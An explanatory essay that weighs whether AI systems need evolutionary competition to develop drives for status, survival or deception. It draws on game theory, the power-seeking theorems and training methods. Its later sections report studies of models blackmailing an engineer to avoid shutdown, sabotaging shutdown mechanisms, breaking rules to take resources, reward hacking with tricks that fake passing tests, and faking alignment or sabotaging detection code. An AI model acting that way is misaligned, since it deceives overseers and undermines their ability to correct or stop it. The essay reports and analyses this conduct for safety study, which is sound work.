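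An evolutionary program might handle the same task by making 100 altered copies of the model, testing them all and breeding from the best 20. A copy that did badly would be discarded, along with anything it had got right. Gradient descent instead corrects the model's parameters and carries them forward, however badly the model did. Every living animal descends from ancestors that survived and bred, so traits that helped them do so could accumulate, but a model in training reaches the next step whether or not it does anything to get there.

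### What machine learning selects for

In *The Resource Frame*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2026) accepts that selection shapes AI systems, but argues that it selects for how well something does a job and never for a system's own persistence. Training keeps parameter values that reduce the error. Researchers keep network designs that learn efficiently, training procedures that reliably yield useful systems, and datasets that lead to the behaviour they want.

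AI systems can therefore do without much that organisms need. Drexler gives the example of a fleet of deployed systems that pool their experience and share parameter updates. Each system benefits from what the others encounter, so knowledge accumulates without any one system having to last. Useful designs also spread between unrelated systems, because one research team can immediately adopt another's invention, whereas bats will never acquire the wings of birds.

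He also contrasts the two processes as ways of learning. In gradient descent, even a poor intermediate state holds information that leads to a better one, while a failed organism contributes only the removal of its genes. That removal does carry information, because it shifts gene frequencies in the population, where the effects of natural selection accumulate. But it carries very little, because there is no way to tell from an animal's death which of its thousands of genes was at fault, whereas a gradient provides a correction for every parameter.

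Like Boudry and Friederich, Drexler compares AI systems to domestic animals. He claims that "foundational survival drives don't emerge by default from current ML development", but he doesn't conclude that AI systems are safe. He worries about systems that become very good at giving people what they appear to want, and he accepts that a model can pick up goal-seeking behaviour from the human writing it learns to predict.

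To defend his claim about what happens by default, Drexler argues that people who fear AI carry the heavier burden of proof. He says they must show that every sufficiently capable system becomes dangerous, while he need only show that some designs do not. But one safe design can't establish what usually happens. Persistence can also help a system achieve its objective even when it isn't part of that objective. Drexler accepts that survival is useful to a system that really acts on long-term goals, so his case depends on how often training produces such systems.

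### A slow learner that builds fast ones

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, by the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023), argues against the idea that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead as human abilities did. It describes evolution as one learning process wrapped around another. An animal's brain learns throughout its life, while evolution changes the genome a little once per generation, according to which animals bred. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, the brain takes about 1.2 billion learning steps for each step of evolution.

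When an animal dies, everything it learned is lost, unless its species can pass knowledge on through culture. Evolution can only make slight changes to the next brain, including the circuits that make some experiences rewarding, so it cannot correct an animal that is learning the wrong thing.

Developers usually spend most of their computing power on one large model and adjust its parameters directly. Pope points out that researchers have also tried nested schemes, including one whose inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computing as its outer loop. Later work got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop. Even 40 to one is tiny compared with a ratio of a billion to one.

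The difference matters for drives because an animal keeps learning from rewarding experiences throughout its life. A person who enjoys approval can move to a new country and learn new ways to win it. An ordinary training step instead strengthens particular responses. According to Pope, training a model to do something in one circumstance mainly makes similar actions more likely in similar circumstances. This looks more like teaching a strategy, in the sense used earlier for poker, than installing a drive, although a network may generalise in ways its trainers did not expect.

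Critics of contrasts like Pope's have suggested treating a model's parameters as its genome and whatever it works out during a long task as its lifetime learning. On that view, gradient descent is the slow outer process, like evolution. They add that a separate network trained to predict people's ratings, when used to score a chatbot, plays roughly the role of innate reward. These comparisons weaken Pope's distinction, but two of his differences remain. The parameters store detailed behaviour that a genome has no room for, and developers can look at what a model has learned and train it again.

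### Innate rewards and the wish for approval

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) looks for the source of human social motives in the brain's reward function. In his account, evolution supplied a list of innate rewards, and each person's brain learns what to want by pursuing them. His *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* describes a list with dozens of entries, such as pain being bad and eating when hungry being good. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* similarly proposes that evolution built many highly specific training signals into the brain.

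Byrnes thinks four of the rewards explain much of social life. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward works the same way when the friend is thinking about oneself, so it feels good to be liked or admired. The feelings reverse for enemies. Schadenfreude Reward makes their suffering pleasant, and Provocation Reward makes it pleasant to annoy them.

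Approval Reward explains the desire for status, so this list doesn't need a separate entry for it. Approval Reward makes it gratifying to impress people one looks up to, and one learns from experience what impresses them. Byrnes gives the example of a child who becomes proud of an encyclopedic knowledge of Disney princesses because the cool older kids like them.

Other social habits may need several stages of learning. In the discussion under *Social drives 2*, a reader doubted that a wish for approval could explain why people first began to punish norm-breakers. Byrnes replied that anger can start from ordinary conflicts, such as when one sister wants pizza, the other wants sushi and their parents can order only one. Everybody then learns that people get angry at those who do things they think are bad. After that, someone who admires an honest friend can win the friend's approval by getting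 angry at a liar. Byrnes admitted that this is speculative. To his knowledge, nobody has identified the groups of neurons that would mark other people as friends or enemies.

If Byrnes is right, competition shaped human social life by determining which rewards people have, while an AI's programmers can choose its reward function as they like. Gradient descent does not add an Approval Reward on its own. Byrnes would leave out the two rewards directed at enemies, and he doesn't want machines to inherit bloodlust or status-seeking. So far, this supports Zador and LeCun, because a machine that takes no innate pleasure in being admired lacks one well-known reason to want admiration.

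But in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), Byrnes predicts that superintelligent AI will by default be willing to lie, cheat and steal whenever this serves its ends, with no concern for who lives or dies. He thinks honesty, pride in one's virtues and respect for norms come from Approval Reward, which also produces status-seeking. A machine without the evolutionary history that produced this reward may therefore lack the usual human reasons for decency as well as the drive for status. He thinks Sympathy Reward alone would not be enough, because a powerful machine that cared only about pleasure might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips.

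Byrnes is also unsure whether copying human social rewards into a machine would work, and he went back and forth on the question for a long time. He presents it as an argument between an optimist and a pessimist. People's honesty may depend partly on some chance of getting caught by others of comparable power. If the pessimist is right that it does, motives that evolved among near-equals could fail in a machine far more powerful than anyone who might catch it.

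Byrnes's predictions concern a hypothetical AI that learns by reward in the way he thinks the brain does. They do not directly apply to today's chatbots, because he holds that language models still get most of their power from imitating human text. But they expose a gap in the argument of Zador and LeCun, who treat the absence of a drive to dominate as reassuring without considering what other motives would be absent.

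### Does the update rule matter?

All three writers contrast evolution with machine learning as whole processes, which differ both in how they change a system and in what they score. These two differences can be separated, because random mutation and gradient descent are nearly equivalent in simple cases.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a procedure with a single network. The computer adds a small random number to every parameter and compares the new error with the old. It always keeps a change that doesn't raise the error. If the error rises by $\Delta U$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\beta \Delta U}$, where a larger $\beta$ means less tolerance for bad changes. When the mutations are very small and have variance $\sigma^2$, the parameters $x$ move on average according to

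$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla U(x),$$

which is gradient descent with a step size of $\beta\sigma^2/2$. Individual runs scatter around this average.

The earlier example with one parameter, $w$, and an error of $(w-3)^2$ shows why. At $w = 0$, a small increase lowers the error and a small decrease raises it. Suppose each mutation is $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ with equal chance, and $\beta = 0.5$. The computer accepts every increase. A decrease raises the error by 0.61, so the computer accepts it with probability $e^{-0.305}$, or about 74 per cent. The average move is $0.05 - 0.05 \times 0.74 = 0.013$, while the formula predicts 0.015. With mutations of 0.01, the average is 0.000148 and the prediction is 0.000150. Random mutation followed by a test therefore moves $w$ in the same direction as gradient descent, though far more slowly than a program that calculates the gradient.

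Whitelam and colleagues checked the result on networks that learned to reproduce a sine wave. They trained a shallow network with 90 parameters and a deeper one with 7,489, rejecting any mutation that increased the error. In both, the average over many independent runs closely followed gradient descent with a fixed step length. The match worsened as the mutations grew.

In an online argument over a similar derivation, a critic objected that the equivalence between evolution and gradient descent means little. The critic argued that the noise in mutation differs from that in ordinary training, and that the step size depends on the gradient in a different way. A real population also spreads out, so different groups can move towards different solutions, much as one species splits into several. The derivation's author replied that practical training methods change the step size all the time, and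 that the shared tendency to move along the gradient is more than a vague resemblance.

For the question of social motives, the more important limit is that the theorem describes a network that mutates alone, with no rivals or competing descendants. Whitelam and colleagues assumed that the error is a fixed function of one network's parameters, and they stressed that their result does not require a population. Their theorem therefore links gradient descent to the hill-climbing part of evolution, but not to the competition that made Hawks, bluffs and alliances advantageous.

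### A population inside one learner

A second mathematical link does include frequency-dependent selection. Biologists use the replicator equation to describe how the share of each strategy in a population changes. If $\pi(a)$ is the share that plays strategy $a$, $u(a,\pi)$ is its payoff and $\bar{u}(\pi)$ is the population's average payoff, then

$$\dot{\pi}(a) = \pi(a)\,[\,u(a,\pi) - \bar{u}(\pi)\,],$$

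where the dot stands for the rate of change. Strategies that do better than average grow. In a population with 20 per cent Hawks and the payoffs used earlier, a Hawk averages 1.4 and the whole population averages 0.92. The share of Hawks therefore grows at a rate of $0.2 \times 0.48 = 0.096$.

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, applied this equation to a single learner. They let $\pi(a)$ stand for the probability that the learner chooses action $a$. Such a set of probabilities is called a policy, and policy-gradient methods adjust it to raise the expected reward. If each action has its own score $y(a)$ and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, one ordinary policy-gradient step of size $\eta$ is

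$$\Delta y(a) = \eta\,\pi(a)\,[\,u(a) - \bar{u}\,].$$

The replicator equation corresponds to the same step without the factor $\pi(a)$. Actions that do better than the learner's average become more common, just as successful strategies do in a population.

The extra factor makes a learner slow to return to an action it has almost given up. Hennes and colleagues demonstrated this in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match. The opponent showed heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails afterwards, and the learner had a third option that always lost. The learner's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game with ordinary policy gradients, but stayed constant with Hedge, a method equivalent to a step-by-step version of the replicator equation.

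A modified method, the natural gradient, measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities, which removes the factor. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) reports the same relationship for softmax weights, where ordinary gradient ascent closely resembles the replicator equation and natural gradient ascent recovers it.

This exact match requires a single situation, a separate score for every action, and knowledge of what every action would have earned. Large models face many situations, their actions share parameters, so making one more likely alters others, and they usually learn only from the actions they try. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that when the two methods learn from samples, their average updates are nearly identical, but the replicator-style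 update varies more because it has to correct for how often the learner tries each action.

### One learner, three objectives

The Hawk-Dove game can now show how much depends on the update rule and how much on what it improves. Let one learner play Hawk with probability $p$. If $J$ is the payoff that training tries to raise, the natural-gradient update is

$$\dot{p} = p(1-p)\,\frac{dJ}{dp}.$$

Against opponents who play Hawk with probability $q$, the learner's expected payoff is

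$$J = p(2-3q) + (1-p)(1-q),$$

so $dJ/dp = 1 - 2q$. More aggression pays as long as fewer than half of the opponents are Hawks.

If the opponents never change and 30 per cent of them are Hawks, then $dJ/dp = 0.4$ whatever the learner does, so training always turns it into a Hawk.

If the learner instead plays a copy of itself, $q$ always equals $p$. Suppose training credits each copy with its own payoff and treats the other copy's behaviour as fixed. Then $dJ/dp = 1 - 2p$, which is positive when $p$ is below one half and negative when it is above, so $p$ settles at one half, the same balance the animal population reached.

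Now let training raise the average payoff of the two copies, counting the fact that a change in $p$ changes them both. With $q = p$ the payoff is

$$J = p(2-3p) + (1-p)^2 = 1 - 2p^2.$$

Its slope is $-4p$, so any aggression lowers the score and the learner becomes a Dove.

| What training raises | $\dot{p}$ | at $p = 0.2$ | at $p = 0.8$ | Final $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff against fixed opponents, 30% Hawks | $0.4\,p(1-p)$ | +0.064 | +0.064 | 1 |
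| Own payoff against a copy | $p(1-p)(1-2p)$ | +0.096 | −0.096 | ½ |
| Average payoff of both copies | $-4p^2(1-p)$ | −0.128 | −0.512 | 0 |

The food, the injuries and the update rule are the same in every row, so the differences between rows come from the objective alone. Ordinary policy gradients would reach the same end points more slowly, since they only multiply each rate by another positive factor. The update rule matters more in some other games. Hennes and colleagues found that in a lopsided version of rock-paper-scissors, time-averaged play converged to the equilibrium under the replicator equation but not under ordinary policy gradients.

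The most aggressive learner in the table is the one trained against opponents that don't learn. Unlike an evolving population, these opponents never get more dangerous, so the learner can exploit them without limit. Training without rival learners therefore doesn't guarantee mild behaviour if the environment contains someone to exploit. The learner's aggression is still only a strategy, and the same training would turn it into a Dove if 60 per cent of the opponents were Hawks.

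The rows for the two copies differ less than they seem to, because in each the same parameter controls both players and their average score is always $1 - 2p^2$. Starting from $p = 0.2$, training on individual payoffs lowers that average from 0.92 to 0.5, even though every small step improves the learner's result against its current opponent. Shared parameters produce cooperation only if training also accounts for their effects on both players. Likewise, the unrelated robots signalled helpfully only when selection acted on whole colonies.

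### Answers scored against their siblings

Group-relative policy optimisation, a method for training language models that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is harder to classify. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a grader marks each one. The training program subtracts the group's average from each mark and divides the result by the standard deviation of the marks, a measure of their spread. It then makes answers with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable.

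Suppose one of four answers is correct and gets a mark of 1, while the others get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct answer receives a credit of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If three of the four had been correct, each correct answer would have received only 0.58. The same answer can receive three times as much credit when it is the only correct one as when it is one of three. The credits within any group add up to zero.

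The other answers in the group mainly serve as a baseline, although the comparison resembles competition. As long as a grader checks each answer separately, the comparison affects how strongly training reinforces a correct answer, but not which answers are correct. Hennes and colleagues note that subtracting the same amount from every action's payoff has no effect on the policy, because only the differences between payoffs matter. The answers also don't start competing lineages, because they all come from one set of parameters, which is updated slightly and then used to generate the next group.

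Training can still reward competition between answers that come from the same parameters. Suppose the four answers are programs running on one computer, and all would normally pass. Their marks would be equal, so none would receive any credit. If one program breaks the other three, it receives 1.73 and they receive −0.58 each. Training then makes sabotage more likely and honest work less likely, although the same model wrote all four programs. If the update credited each program only with its own mark, breaking the others would earn no extra credit. In ordinary use, this sabotage cannot happen because the answers cannot affect one another. But a grader that ranked the answers against each other would bring back some rivalry even without sabotage, because an answer could then succeed by looking better than the others.

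### Evolution as multi-agent training

Sabotage of this kind would put the model in an environment where its own behaviour changes which behaviour is rewarded. In an online debate about evolutionary analogies, one participant argued that people usually contrast evolution with the wrong kind of machine learning. Supervised learning, in which a model learns to match given answers, typically has a fixed target, while an animal's best course depends on what others are doing. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several learning agents affect one another's rewards, an agent's best course also depends on the others. The participant's example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. A trick that beats weak early versions will win for a while, then stop working once every version in the pool can defend against it.

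The other side of the debate answered that AlphaGo was rewarded for winning throughout its training, and only the best way to win changed. By contrast, natural selection may favour bacteria that make a toxin at one time and bacteria that do not at another. It also gave humans a mixture of motives, some only loosely connected to having children.

The reply is right that rivalry does not require an evolving population. In the Hawk-Dove example, replacing fixed opponents with a learning copy made the payoff of aggression depend on how common aggression was, even though the payoff table stayed the same. But AlphaGo's opponents could only change which moves won, and could not add a reward for rank or for anything else outside the game.

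## How one training run can produce deception and power-seeking without rivals

Even a reward as narrow as AlphaGo's can make something useful without directly rewarding it. A delivery robot scored only on deliveries still does better with a charged battery. If staying switched on or controlling resources is useful in the same way, a machine could seek power even if none of its predecessors competed for it. A model could also learn deception from human writing in its training data, or from a grader that rewards deceptive answers that fool it.

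### Coffee, chess and the off switch

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) warned that without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) gave the core argument that a machine can't play chess when it is off, so one whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on. The same reasoning applies to most other goals, which is the idea behind instrumental convergence.

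Stuart Russell gave the argument a mathematical form in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of shutdown is 1 per cent. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing is the best policy. This holds however small the chance of shutdown, as long as pressing the button doesn't reduce the reward.

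LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would leave out a penalty for pressing the button. With a penalty of 0.05, the robot in the example would expect 0.95 from pressing it, and would do so only if the chance of shutdown exceeded 5 per cent. LeCun pointed out that the robot has no further reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. Zador added that attacking people invites retaliation, which works like a penalty. Another participant, Richard Mallah, objected that nobody could write every necessary caveat into an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they get it right.

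These replies concern how reliably people will set the penalties, not whether the arithmetic is right. Russell has already shown that competition isn't necessary, since his robot has no survival instinct and no ancestors.

Maarten Boudry disagrees, and argued in an essay for Human Progress that people misread the word "goal". Evolution gave animals goals that persist across situations, while a program's goal is confined to its task. He therefore expects a robust drive for self-preservation only in systems bred by blind selection or unwisely programmed to have one. He also uses the example of a chess computer, pointing out that no chess engine resists when someone switches it off just before checkmate.

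He is right about chess engines, but that is because they consider only board positions and legal moves. No legal move affects the power switch, so an engine's indifference to it doesn't show what a machine would do if it could reason about the switch. Within the game, engines behave much as Omohundro would expect. An engine whose only goal was checkmate, and that could search far enough ahead, would protect its queen in most positions because queens help to deliver mate, but would give it up immediately if the sacrifice won. Protecting the queen is a strategy rather than a drive, and it requires no special instruction or history of selection.

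Boudry also suggests a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the reward to zero. In the coffee example, a robot that accepts shutdown already gets zero, so it would lose nothing by resisting. It could still gain by keeping the human away from the switch, unless the rule counted that as resistance. A safer rule would have to make shutdown no worse for the robot than carrying on, and recognise every form of resistance.

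### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle whether such worries come only from treating machines as people, citing Zador and LeCun's article as an example of that view. They modelled the world as a finite set of states, with a reward function that gives each state a number, and asked how many reward functions make avoiding shutdown the best choice.

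Suppose an agent maximizes its long-run average reward. It can settle in any of three rooms or enter "off", which it can never leave. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four places, and "off" gets the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, the best policy keeps the agent running. With 99 rooms, staying on would be best in 99 per cent of the arrangements. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this result for environments with suitable symmetries. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it best to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them don't resemble the game's usual score.

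They defined the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the most reward the agent can collect from $s$ onwards under reward function $R$, $\gamma$ is the discount on each later step, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is an average over reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ excludes the reward for the agent's current state. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

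Power here means having good options, not controlling people. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others. Their proofs cover optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. The count also treats every arrangement of rewards alike, whereas designers choose rewards on purpose. The result isn't specific to shutdown. "Off" stands out because it is a single place with no way out, and in the example, 18 of the 24 arrangements also make it best to avoid settling in the left-hand room.

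The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) used this feature against the theorem in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He replaced the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent can count sheep for ever but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting argument implies that most reward functions favour going there, so designers could remove the threat by offering agents a Dreamland. It is more plausible that a sensible agent would see little difference between Dreamland and being switched off, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

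Thorstad's deeper objection is that an agent's values are not drawn at random. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but the fact that they could be swapped does not make him likely to rob her. Money would also help with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank, because robbery conflicts with his other aims. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the same reasoning to survival, which may help an agent with one of its goals and conflict with the rest.

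Turner also has reservations. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), he and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour. They showed that similar tendencies arise in any decision process that can be directed at different outcomes by changing a parameter, such as its utility function. On his website, TurnTrout, Turner wrote that the earlier paper relied heavily on the mistaken assumption that a trained agent aims for reward. Reward adjusts the parameters during training, but the theorems don't establish whether the resulting system aims for reward or anything else in particular.

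*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) is more sympathetic to the claim that power is useful for most goals, and finds some truth in it. But an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. Money may be the more powerful option for one agent and a friend's goodwill for another. Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which a robot fetching coffee does not have.

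So goals alone can lead to self-preservation, but the mathematics does not establish how often a trained model will have such goals. Language models complicate matters because their training data contains many examples of human scheming.

### Learning from people who competed

Suppose that in many stories an employee who is about to lose his job finds proof of his boss's affair. If blackmail follows in three out of ten of these stories, a model that predicts well will give it a probability of about 30 per cent. The model has learned this competitive behaviour from the stories, without having a rival, a grudge or a job to lose.

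The people who wrote the training text, and their ancestors, did compete with rivals, so imitation cannot show that deception would exist in a world without competition. But it does invalidate the inference from an AI's own history to its behaviour, which Zador and LeCun's argument requires.

After a model has learned to predict text, its developers train it to answer as a helpful assistant. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* proposes that the network simulates a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the system behaves. It leaves open whether this later training also adds goals beyond the character's, and whether longer training will make future systems less like characters.

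In 2025 Anthropic placed sixteen models from several companies in simulated workplaces. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes the models as facing imminent shutdown and having access to compromising information about the engineer responsible. Anthropic reported that in one version, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs.

Boudry called the scenario ham-fisted because every detail pointed towards blackmail and sympathetic colleagues wrote about the coming shutdown as if it were an execution. He thinks Claude simply continued the story, and he quotes Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who compares this to a model writing romance when placed in a romance novel. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) accepts much of the criticism, noting that researchers removed the ethically acceptable ways out and that Anthropic had not seen such blackmail in practice. It still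 concludes that the tendency is genuine.

One of Anthropic's own results makes the criticism harder to assess. Claude blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. This suggests that an obviously artificial scenario can lower the rate of blackmail as well as raise it. It does not refute the role-play account, because a model that recognises a test may switch to playing an AI on its best behaviour.

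In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry denies that language models deceive. He argues that a deceiver in biology has something at stake. A moth with misleading wing patterns understands nothing, but its genes spread if the patterns work. A deployed chatbot's future, he says, doesn't depend on whether people believe its false statements. He adds that a language model left alone will wait for input indefinitely. One commenter replied that AI agents now pursue goals over increasingly long periods, and mentioned the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

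It makes no difference to the recipient of a blackmail email whether the sender had genes or wanted anything. Boudry accepts this practical point, and he thinks the capacity for such role-play is reason enough to deny today's agents unrestricted access to people's email and bank accounts.

The cause of a model's deception or power-seeking helps predict what it will do in other settings. If the model is role-playing, the behavior should follow the cues of the scene and stop when the scene changes. If the behavior is a calculated strategy, it should appear wherever it is useful, including in mundane settings. If it comes from a drive, it should appear even where it is not useful.

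### Rule-breaking in dull offices

Tests of shutdown resistance have often failed to separate these possibilities. For example, researchers at Palisade, an AI safety group, found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while working on simple maths problems. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the objection that the models may have done this because their instructions conflicted, rather than because they had a goal of surviving.

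In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten models on seven routine computing tasks, designed with as little drama and ambiguity as they could manage. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a cost-control program is about to end a long computation, and the agent can either save its progress and ask for an extension or disable the shutdown control. In another, the agent can avoid a budget shortfall by taking credits from another team without approval. Each model attempted eight versions of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

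The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these. The rate rose most, by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline, when the researchers blocked the official procedure so that the agent could complete the task only by breaking the rules. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect, nor did some other changes in framing.

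The results look more like strategy than either role-play or a drive to survive. If the models had mainly been following dramatic cues, the stakes would probably have mattered more and the blocked procedure less. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that they recorded actions and did not identify causes. Some of the shortcuts, such as submitting a job from the wrong account, also have little to do with power.

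The low overall rate partly supports Thorstad. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer quickly, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. He took this as a sign that language models understand human aims too well to pursue an instruction at all costs. But some runs in the experiment show that a model can break a clearly stated rule to finish a task, although moving another team's credits is very far from the disempowerment of humanity that Thorstad was discussing.

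### Fooling the grader

Training by reward offers a more direct explanation for rule-breaking. On a hard programming task with an automatic test, honest attempts might pass 30 per cent of the time, while a trick that exploits the test passes 90 per cent. If the model tries the trick once in every 100 attempts, its average score is 0.306. The trick beats that average by 0.594 and honest work falls just short of it, so training makes the trick more common. On an easy task where honest attempts pass 95 per cent of the time, the same training would make the trick rarer.

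AI researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. It can happen without a rival model, as long as a fake can fool the grader, much as the bolas spider's scent fools moths. The grader does not evolve better defences on its own, but its developers can repair it once they notice the problem.

Such behaviour is common in current models. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well through actions the designers had not intended. Every model tested did so at a non-negligible rate in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest rates and Claude models the lowest. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks raised the rate substantially. Countermeasures applied during use reduced it but did not eliminate it.

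Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) examined whether a habit of fooling tests spreads to other behavior. The researchers took a model that had learned to predict text and trained it further on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. One trick was to make a program exit early with a code that signals success, so that the tests appeared to pass. They then trained the model by reward on real programming tasks from Claude's training, chosen because these tricks could work on them.

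The model learned to cheat, as expected, and its scores on unrelated measures of bad behaviour rose at the same point in training. When asked a simple question about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned with its developers in about half of its responses. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of runs. The researchers had never trained it to do either. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but much of the bad behaviour persisted when it worked as an agent.

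When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The rewarded actions were the same, so the rewards alone cannot explain the sabotage. A likely explanation is that human writing links cheating with other kinds of bad character. Learning to cheat would then make a model more like someone who also lies and sabotages, but only if the cheating went against its instructions.

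The experiment made cheating easy to learn, since the documents described the tricks and the tasks allowed them, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary training has this result. But it shows that a single model can acquire deceptive behaviour well beyond what was rewarded. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes from recent evidence that reward hacking generalises widely.

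### Which motives does training keep?

In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the behavioral selection model, a way to reason about the motives behind such behaviour. In this model, a motive gains influence over an AI system to the extent that it causes behaviour that training reinforces. Because training scores only behaviour, any motive that reliably leads to high-scoring actions can persist, regardless of what it would lead to in other situations.

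Suppose a model faces 100 training tasks. On 90 of them, honest work gets full marks, and on the other ten only a trick does. A model motivated to help the user scores 90. A model motivated to get high marks scores 100, because it uses the trick when necessary. So does a model motivated to gain influence after training, if it understands that low marks would lead training to change it. A model with a mix of habits, honest on some kinds of task and deceptive on others, could also score 100.

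Training on these marks favours all three alternatives over the wish to help, but does not favour any one of the three over the others. Which one emerges depends on what the model had already learned from text and on which motive training reaches most easily. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that wanting reward and related motives are natural candidates because they are simple goals that need no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. If developers corrected all ten faulty tasks, the wish to help would score only as well as the alternatives, so training would still not favour it.

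*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that motives with nearly identical effects in training can lead to very different behaviour after deployment. For example, a system that wants high marks might behave well wherever it expects someone to check its work, while one that wants lasting influence might behave well until it no longer needs approval. The post also acknowledges an important omission, that an AI system may change its motives by reflecting on them.

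This partly resembles the population inside one learner described earlier, because motives gain or lose influence according to their results. But these motives are not separate individuals with offspring. To do well, a motive has to produce actions that the grader scores highly, and it doesn't need to defeat or deceive the other motives.

Under this model, a strategy could also become something like a drive. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In a new environment with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Collecting keys had always led to success in training, so training had never separated it from the goal of opening chests. Thorstad expects this kind of mistake to become rarer as systems learn from wider experience, and a language model can easily explain why hoarding keys is pointless. But if resources or freedom from interference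 helped in nearly all of a system's training tasks, wider experience might instead strengthen the habit of seeking them.

### Why status is harder to explain

A single training run can produce deception more easily than the other traits that biologists attribute to competition. A fallible grader can reward deception, human writing contains many examples of it, and an agent with almost any goal may sometimes find it useful. Self-preservation and resource-gathering depend more on instrumental reasoning, though a model can also imitate the pleas and threats of a person in danger. A model can learn how coalitions work from written accounts of alliances and betrayals, but it has little use for a coalition unless it meets potential partners.

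Status is different, because a model that faces only a grader has no rivals who would remember its wins and give way. Human ratings can reward flattery, which looks a little like a wish for admiration. But a model whose only goal is high ratings would belittle itself just as readily if raters preferred that, whereas an animal that wants rank for its own sake would resist. Imitation could produce a character who craves admiration, as many human characters do, but later training can favour a modest one without losing anything the task requires. Zador and LeCun's argument is therefore much stronger on the desire to dominate, the main subject of their article, than on survival or deception.

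## Self-play and multi-agent reinforcement learning as sources of rivalry

A model has rivals during training if its developers make it play against other learners. In self-play, which is one kind of multi-agent reinforcement learning, those learners are current or past copies of the same model. Programs have learned backgammon, Go and poker this way, and researchers now use self-play to train language models too. It is the most direct reply to Zador and LeCun because the competition takes place inside the training run.

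### The self-play loop

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three two-player games: noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker, and a simple negotiation.

1. It picks one of the games and has a single model play both sides, with a prompt stating which side the model is on.
2. The model plays to the end, writing out its reasoning before each move.
3. The rules of the game give the winner 1 and the loser −1, or both 0 for a draw.
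4. The program compares each side's score with the recent average for that side of that game. Responses from a side that beat its average become more probable, and responses from a side that fell short become less probable.
5. The updated model takes over both sides, and the loop starts again.

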